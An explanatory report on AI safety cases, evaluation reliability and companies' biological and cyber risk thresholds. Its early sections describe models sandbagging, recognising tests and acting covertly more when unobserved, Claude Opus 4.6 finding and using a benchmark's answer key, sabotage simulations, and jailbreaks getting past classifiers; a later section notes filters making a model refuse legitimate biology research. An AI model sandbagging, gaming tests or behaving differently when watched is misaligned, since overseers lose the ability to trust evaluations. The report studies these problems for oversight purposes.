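An inability claim is only as reliable as the effort put into the tests, and the effort needed depends on the threat actor. A few weeks of ordinary prompting may represent the data analyst well. To represent a state, according to Goemans and colleagues, testers should add tools, retrain the model on successful examples and keep refining the prompts until further work brings little improvement. Even that may not be enough, since a state could train the model on a private collection of security flaws that the testers have never seen. Better methods may also appear after release, so a model that was incapable when tested could be capable months later without any change to its weights. The paper's remedy is to set the danger level cautiously low.

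The model might also be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than it can. Retraining the model on examples is the main check on this, but it can miss sandbagging if the examples demonstrate a method the model can't learn, when it could have succeeded by another. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed models underperforming on evaluations in experiments.

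In its scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model with harmful aims of its own could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The company tested for both and concluded that the model lacked at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the company had not ruled out sandbagging. It rates the stealth results as moderate support for the claim that the model did not show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. It rates the situational awareness results the same way.

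### Models that recognise tests

Propensity claims are harder to support with tests, because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a main development since its previous edition that models more often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows how a claim can be false when a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Its central quantity is the rate of a behaviour in tests minus the rate in real use. In an invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5% + 20%, or 25%, and the claim is false although the test seemed to confirm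 it.

An evaluator has to measure a model's behavior in tests and in real use separately, because an average of the two can hide a difference between them. If one model always behaves well in tests and never in real use, and another behaves well half of the time in both, an equal mix of the two settings gives both models an average of 50%. More testing with the same mix would not tell them apart.

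Some claims are more reliable than others. "The model can do this" remains true because the testers saw it happen. "The model does this 5% of the time" becomes a rough estimate at best, and "the model does this less than 10% of the time" may be false.

Little is known about how large the difference is for real models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic examined a model's internal states and found signs that the model recognised a test in 26% of the problems from one coding benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. They emphasise that recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. A model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being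 in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the improvement that OpenAI had achieved through training may therefore have come from the model noticing the tests, though nobody measured how often it acted covertly in real use.

A model can also get an inflated score when it recognizes that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was probably facing BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and had then found and used the answer key.

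*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models did little better than chance at telling real coding sessions by the AI Security Institute's staff from ordinary tasks run in its test software. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use when prompted to try. This suggests that the software was realistic enough and that the models recognised the tests by their sabotage scenarios. That is harder to fix, because a test of sabotage has to include a chance to commit it. OpenAI's September 2026 caveat about GPT-6 Astra shows that the problem persisted.

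Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors publish a restricted claim beside the original. For the OpenAI work, the restricted claim would be that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions. A broader claim would require repeating the test in a setting that resembles real use. Where no such setting exists, as with many staged red-team scenarios, the claim about deployment stays undetermined. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied the method only to published incidents and have not run new tests.

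Control arguments are less vulnerable to these problems because they assume the model has bad intentions. They still depend on tests of what the model can do, so sandbagging can undermine them.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Safety cases came from older industries, including Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965. Some of the strongest criticism of them also comes from people who study conventional accidents. According to Clymer and colleagues, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson complains that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice the omissions. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his 2009 inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on how the system could fail.

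Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion everyone had already reached. AI developers who write their own safety cases are clearly at risk of this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a developer arguing that its model lacks a dangerous cyber capability could, through confirmation bias, pick proxy tasks that are less likely to reveal it.

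Clymer and colleagues reply that regulators should review a risk case alongside every safety case. Regulators would fund independent experts to write the risk case, so that at least as much expert effort goes into arguing against the AI system's safety as for it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are sceptical. They note that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that using the two together would fail.

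Other authors make more modest claims for the method. Goemans and colleagues write that their template doesn't guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument and warns that a case of this kind might not be sound even for near-term systems. These caveats answer the charge of false confidence, at least for people who read them, but they don't address threats that nobody thought of.

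Outside reviewers can find some of the weak premises in a safety case. The six people who examined Google DeepMind's looked for ways to cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, and gave two examples from recent history. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 an error in newly installed software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both times, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide it. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, which is enough to cast doubt on Google DeepMind's premise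 that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic objection that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to build a model first and then argue from tests that it is safe to release. The comparison has limits because, as Lee and colleagues observe, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. But developers make relevant choices earlier, such as which biology texts to include in the training data, and a safety case could record them.

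They also criticise the cyber template for resting its claim about new types of attack directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument matters because the evidence consists of monitoring, a plan for revising the case and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. These measures concern what the company would do after a new type of attack appeared, and don't show that the system can't enable one. The template also lists as defeaters that harm could come too fast for the monitors and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

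### Who uses safety cases

Britain has legally required operators of offshore installations to produce safety cases since 1992. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their voluntary safety frameworks, and that the UK institute has had a research programme on them since 2024. Anthropic's risk reports, which the independent evaluator METR reviews, serve a similar purpose.

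There is less public evidence that these documents influence decisions. Google DeepMind published its scheming case in full and released the tests behind it, making it one of the best-documented examples. Yet *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) could not establish whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. The review took about four person-months for one round of comments, and the paper leaves open whether reviewers could work fast enough for a commercial release schedule.

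## Biological-misuse claims by four AI companies in 2025

Biological weapons are where AI companies most openly changed the kind of argument they make. Until the spring of 2025, the companies that published tests for this danger said their models could not significantly help an attacker. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all said their most powerful models might provide such help, but that safeguards would prevent the harm.

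### How the wording changed

In May, Anthropic released two models and became the first of the four companies to make such claims. Its *System card* (2025) covers both models but makes a different kind of claim about each. The smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, "remained below the thresholds of concern" for bioweapons, which is an inability claim. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help from the larger model, Claude Opus 4, so it put Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 is the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are sets of precautions that get stricter as models become more dangerous.

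When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April, it said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". This was still a claim that the models could not yet do so, though they were close. On 17 July the company launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* said that OpenAI would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, the level its earlier models had been close to reaching, and would activate the associated safeguards. It added that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level.

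Google DeepMind had defended Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", the hardest steps in making a weapon. By August it also accepted that its most powerful model might have dangerous capabilities.

xAI started from a different position. As of May it had published no tests for dangerous capabilities at all, so it had no tested inability claim to give up. In August it updated xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and said that it had deployed "filters" against requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It also said that its security was good enough to keep critical model information "from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor".

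Companies had previously added strong safeguards once their tests showed danger, but now they added them because their tests could no longer rule it out. Their claims do not show that models learned to help bioterrorists between April and August. The companies said only that their models "might" provide such help, and OpenAI called its evidence inconclusive.

A company can also say, without contradicting itself, that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that its product is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its thresholds as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Once a model has crossed such a threshold, the safety of the product depends on its safeguards.

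### Whether the tests had supported the inability claims

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses companies' safety practices, thought the earlier claims had been weak too. He argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in spring 2025, that companies reported test results and then asserted that the results indicated safety, usually without explaining why. He also set up a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to review the reports company by company. He knew of almost no other analysis of this kind at the time.

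His clearest example is o3. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It described the first as "reaching saturation", meaning the model scored near the top of the scale. On the other three, the model matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 was below the danger level, and it didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores or what score would have changed it.

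o3 had passed these proxy tasks, so OpenAI needed other evidence for its inability claim, and it presented none. The claim may still have been true, because a model can answer written questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to a novice who can't keep cell cultures alive.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests and mentioned open-ended red-teaming without giving details. Stein-Perlman complained that the company offered no comparison with human performance. Readers couldn't tell whether it thought the model was less capable than an expert, or safe even if it was more capable. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven companies, lists AI baselines and, in brackets, human baselines for the same model's report. Google DeepMind may have added these after Stein-Perlman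 wrote. The institute rated the report's level of detail as moderate. It gave a high rating to Anthropic, which had reported more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic ran more tests, but its reasoning was still not easy to follow. The company gave thresholds for many of its tests of Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which offers little reassurance because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. Stein-Perlman also noticed that the company had changed how it treated LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. Anthropic had called the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger when it assessed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the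 threshold without repeating that warning.

He suspected that testers were also failing to draw out what the models could do, though his evidence came from outside biology. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a similar test and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. He admitted that he chose these examples because they were bad, so they show that large errors happen, but not how common they are or whether they affected the biology tests.

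Anthropic attributed the gap between its scores and METR's to differences in infrastructure, which it said made the two sets "not directly comparable" and which it hoped to reduce. OpenAI has since said that it withholds some biology results because the details could draw attention to harmful ideas. This is a fair reason to keep a red-teamer's findings secret, but a poor reason for not meeting Stein-Perlman's main request, which was to say in advance what score would count as dangerous.

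### Who might misuse a model, and how they would reach it

After the change, the companies' claims were about fairly small attackers. OpenAI's threshold concerned novices. Google DeepMind's later wording concerned attackers with low to medium resources, a different group that could include trained biologists with no money and exclude rich novices. Stein-Perlman summarized the four companies' position as being that the models could substantially help extremists, but not states, to make biological weapons. A chatbot adds less to a state's abilities because a state already has laboratories and specialists.

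An extremist could use such a model through the company's service or obtain a stolen copy of its weights. On the service, the company can run classifiers, which are smaller programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The classifiers run on the company's computers, so they don't restrict a stolen copy, and someone who has one needs to remove only the model's own refusals. A claim that safeguards contain the danger therefore needs separate evidence for each route.

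Safeguards and risks can also vary with how people access the service. A company may run its classifiers in the consumer app but leave them off for certain business customers or its own staff. ChatGPT agent gave users a terminal and connections to outside data sources such as Google Drive, and OpenAI acknowledged that terminal access and a broader reach brought new risks. Test results for the chat app would not automatically have covered the agent.

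| Company | Misuse through the service | Theft of the weights | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers, with a published plan and test evidence | "Highly protected" against most attackers, including organised crime and corporate spies | Whether the classifiers were always on; many insiders |
| OpenAI | Classifiers, with a published plan and test evidence | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Whether the classifiers were always on; which thieves it could stop |
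| Google DeepMind | Safeguards, with almost no description | The second of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation | How it blocked dangerous answers, and how reliably |
| xAI | "Filters", and a model that refuses almost all harmful requests | Secure against "a motivated non-state actor" | What the filters were; any support for the security claim |

Stein-Perlman reviewed these safeguard claims in a follow-up about three months after his first critique and found them uneven. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to bypass, though neither had made a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had not specified that it used classifiers. xAI reported that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when testers used a jailbreak, yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve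 agent sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have intended this and that its filters might be narrow but effective.

He was harsher about security. He thought current models needed RAND's third security level because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached the second level believable, but that level did not meet his standard. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above the second level. He considered xAI's claim very implausible, and the company had offered nothing to support it.

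Anthropic's claim would have been adequate if true, but the company's security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, "access to systems that process model weights". Stein-Perlman thought this probably described many employees. The exclusion also weakens the claim about outsiders, because a criminal who takes over an employee's account can do much of what that employee can do. Anthropic added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman presumed the company could not have met the old version. This is a guess about motive, but the timing makes it reasonable.

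The models supposedly helped states less than any other group in making biological weapons. But states are also the group most capable of stealing the models, and none of the four companies claimed in 2025 to be able to stop them. Only Anthropic said that it wanted to, at a later safety level, and Stein-Perlman did not find the plan credible without more detail. He considered misuse through the companies' services an easier and less important problem than theft, which he expected to matter far more once models could speed up AI research.

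One of the gaps he described has since narrowed, at least on paper. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from 2026, raises the company's security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This standard keeps RAND's second level as a base and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors.

### The wording in 2026

By late 2026, developers were combining the two kinds of claim. They argued that safeguards would keep people with little training from getting help with known weapons, and that the model was unable to do something harder, such as help create a new weapon.

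In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explicitly separates known weapons from novel ones. It judged that the model had "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of "CB-2", the ability to stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. The card for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, divides the claim by threat actor. Anthropic considers the model's help limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, and is uncertain how much it might speed up those who already have the expertise.

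The same division applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which, like their predecessors, differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The safety claim for Fable therefore depends on its filters, while the claim for Mythos depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

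The filters hinder honest users. Anthropic's August post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks but passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. Anthropic conceded that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to refusals applies here, and Anthropic responds by using its access programmes to check who is asking.

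Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Stein-Perlman had asked the same question about novices and known weapons a year and a half earlier. The companies' inability claims now concern a more dangerous level of capability, but readers still cannot easily tell what would refute them.

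OpenAI's claims have a similar structure. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and the table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a separate set of evaluations for the level above, Critical. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes a passage about two experts in pandemic science who tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and reported that the model struggled to come up with creative or novel scenarios. This result supports an inability claim about that kind of attacker, but it is little evidence about whether the model could help an expert carry out an idea they already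 have.

The other passage concerns a simulation in which the model had to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself. OpenAI states that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a concerning result. Admitting this is better than implying that the result was reassuring, but without a threshold, the test cannot yet support a claim about whether the model's performance is concerning.

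SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) now provides some outside evidence about OpenAI's safeguards as well. SecureBio tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One early version had its classifiers turned off, which left only the model's own refusals. It rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, whereas earlier models tested in this way had refused more often. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

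The claim that "the model refuses these requests" was therefore true of the product but mostly false of the early version without classifiers. For a time, then, a user who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says that the US Government Accountability Office could bypass safeguards on four major AI platforms, though for attacks that did not involve biology. This finding gives some reason to doubt safeguard-based claims in general.

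The other two companies have also published newer claims. xAI, which had no tests to show in May 2025, included an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind partly returned to its earlier position, since its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the generation before Gemini 4, again relies on the model's inability to help with misuse. Not every company has kept fully to the change it made in 2025, so readers have to check which argument a company is making for each model.

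### Marginal risk and the need for a baseline

Words such as "help", "uplift" and "significantly" imply a comparison. Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk without it, and the risk without it depends on what else the attacker could use.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a small group trying to make a known pathogen would succeed 1 time in 1,000 with textbooks and a search engine, 2.5 times in 1,000 with existing AI models, and 3 times in 1,000 with a new one. The new model's developer could truthfully say that AI has tripled the group's chances, that the new model raises them by a fifth over existing models, or that it adds 0.05 percentage points. If a success would kill a million people, that last increase, which sounds negligible, means 500 additional expected deaths for each group that tries.

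The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with what attackers can already get, because withholding it would not remove the other models. A government assessing how much danger the whole industry has added should compare today's risk with the risk in a world without these models. If every company uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total danger keeps growing.

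The baseline should also account for safeguards. If a rival's model has the same knowledge but refuses to help, an attacker can't use that knowledge, so a new model without refusals adds a lot to what the attacker can do. A model with published weights and no working safeguards raises the baseline for everyone.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to measure what people could do without the model. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, teams used the model on demanding tasks, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. At eight hours a day, the graders' estimate comes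 to 120 hours, about seven and a half times as long.

These are people's estimates of how they or others would have managed. A control group doing the same task without the model would give a measured baseline. The figure's meaning also depends on whether "without Claude Mythos 5.2" allows Opus 5.5 or a competitor's model. Time saved is only part of marginal risk. The teams reached a plan much sooner, but graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

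A claim that names its baseline can still leave the risk unclear. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk". This is more exact than "low risk", because a critic can test the two models side by side. But few people could use Mythos 5. Two models with the same knowledge of biology pose different risks if one is available to far more people, so Anthropic's claim holds only if the safeguards on the more widely available model make up for the difference in access.

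## Company risk levels and attempts at common terms

Anthropic could compare Opus 5 with Mythos 5 because it had rated both on the same scale. Comparing models from different companies is harder, since each company wrote its own scale, and some scales use the same words for different things.

### Three scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards against that harm in place before it deploys a High model, and some security controls are required earlier. For a Critical model, safeguards must already be working during development.

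A rating of High or Critical does not bar OpenAI from releasing a model. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) called models at the Critical level "unsafe." Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for severe harm "critical capability levels". In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models stealthy and self-aware enough that they might undermine human control, but none for cyberattacks. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable without further argument.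 The company assesses the residual risk of a model that reaches a tracked level, and also writes a safety case for one that reaches a critical level.

Anthropic's label "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) described how the company protected a model, and only indirectly what the model could do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer bases its thresholds on these levels, though "ASL-3 protections" is still a name for existing safeguards. The policy now has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that the harm will not follow. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

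The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused alone might let the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. A reader who sees that Anthropic "follows its policy" should therefore check which set of measures the company means.

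### Below the threshold for cyberattacks

The table compares definitions for a single risk. The wording for Amazon, Microsoft and xAI comes from METR's 2025 comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and may have changed since. A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do |
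|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal |
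| Google DeepMind, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No threshold in the February 2026 policy; the 2025 version listed cyber operations as needing investigation |
| Amazon, critical | Help someone with undergraduate-level skills to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools allow |
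| Microsoft, High | Give a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with major flaws, or let well-resourced experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| xAI | No fixed threshold; the company reported that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional |

Suppose a new model helps a computer science graduate find a valuable flaw in common business software and then writes the attack code automatically, but cannot break into a well-defended network on its own. Amazon would probably have to put it above the threshold. OpenAI could rate it High and truthfully say that it was below Critical. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on how much harm the company expected such attacks to cause, which nobody can infer from the model's abilities. Anthropic's February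 policy has no cyber threshold, although the company does put cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

"Below threshold" therefore means different things at different companies, and the shared word "critical" adds to the confusion. Google DeepMind's critical level for biological weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level (novices making known weapons) than to its Critical level (experts making new ones, or a model completing the work itself). Companies also label attackers' skill differently. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor.

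The companies also measure added danger against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a High model with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its models with whatever research and tools are public, so its threshold could rise as competitors release better models. Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has reached a level, but it may consider the availability of similarly capable public models with few safeguards when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

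Even a single company can describe one level in two ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains High as the ability to develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework's own definition is about automation. A model that gave a human hacker a lot of help with an intrusion but automated nothing would be High by the first description and possibly not by the second. (Critics have separately disputed how OpenAI applied its cyber rules.)

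### How OpenAI applied Critical to Astra

The definitions leave much to judgement, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. By 1 September, the company had decided that the model was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer,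 and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These are strong results, but the definition requires zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI did not say how many systems count as many. The vagueness did little harm here because the company chose the stricter rating, but a company that wanted to avoid that rating could use the same vagueness to justify a lower one.

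OpenAI based its separate claim that Astra was fit for release on safeguards. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that classifiers and account monitoring backed up the refusals. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no number for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, had already called the company's safeguard standard for High models "super vague".

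OpenAI may change its risk levels. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. In November, OpenAI was still using its High and Critical levels to test GPT-6.2.

### What twelve companies have in common

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found more agreement about what a policy should contain than about where to set thresholds. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. All except Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. Nine say when they would halt a deployment, and eight say when they would halt development. Only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, so a "below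 threshold" result from one of the others may reflect less thorough testing.

The most common threats in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but the companies differ on which others they include. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

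*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of the same twelve companies, which METR had not done. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

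| Area | Median score | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The result most relevant to safety claims concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on it. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state its tolerance and then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet if a model shows that sign. They mostly found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and phrases such as "may consider" where a company would have to decide whether to pause.

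The researchers graded what the documents promise and could not see what companies do, so a low score does not prove that a company handles risk badly. They also concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Their criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and another group might weight them differently. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it measures companies against commitments their competitors had already made.

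The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 policy, which replaces predefined safety levels with "a strong argument". The company would probably lose points for specificity because of this change, though its new commitments on outside review might regain some.

### Shared vocabularies

Standards bodies have defined many of the general terms. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts an international definition that a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. It also covers risk tolerance and residual risk, but leaves organisations to set their own tolerance. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define basic terms such as "AI system" and "robustness" in ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). Their older *Guide 51*, for writers of product safety standards, defines safety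 as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values.

None of these documents has levels like High, Critical or ASL-3, and the companies' cyber definitions borrow little from them. Google DeepMind comes closest to the standards outside its cyber definitions, where its framework distinguishes "inherent" risk, before safeguards, from "residual" risk, after them.

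The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described the components of a safety framework and sorted safety evaluations into types. Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Forum as a source of feedback on risk assessment. The Forum's members still set their own risk levels. The International AI Safety Report's glossary defines terms such as "marginal risk" and "safety case". Developers use both terms, but the terms were already in use before the report, so this is poor evidence of its influence.

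Two other vocabularies have had a more visible effect. One is RAND's scale of security levels for model weights. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4 for its most dangerous thresholds. Google DeepMind recommends levels from "2+" to 4, though it says it follows the goals of RAND's levels and not the specific measures RAND lists.

OpenAI now has one definition of cyber risk for its own ratings and another for regulators. The second comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and appears in OpenAI's governance framework, a second framework it wrote for legal compliance. Both the code and the governance framework describe the risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact of attacks. Anthropic likewise keeps its own meaning of "catastrophic risk", which covers existential threats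 and the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's statutory definition in a separate document.

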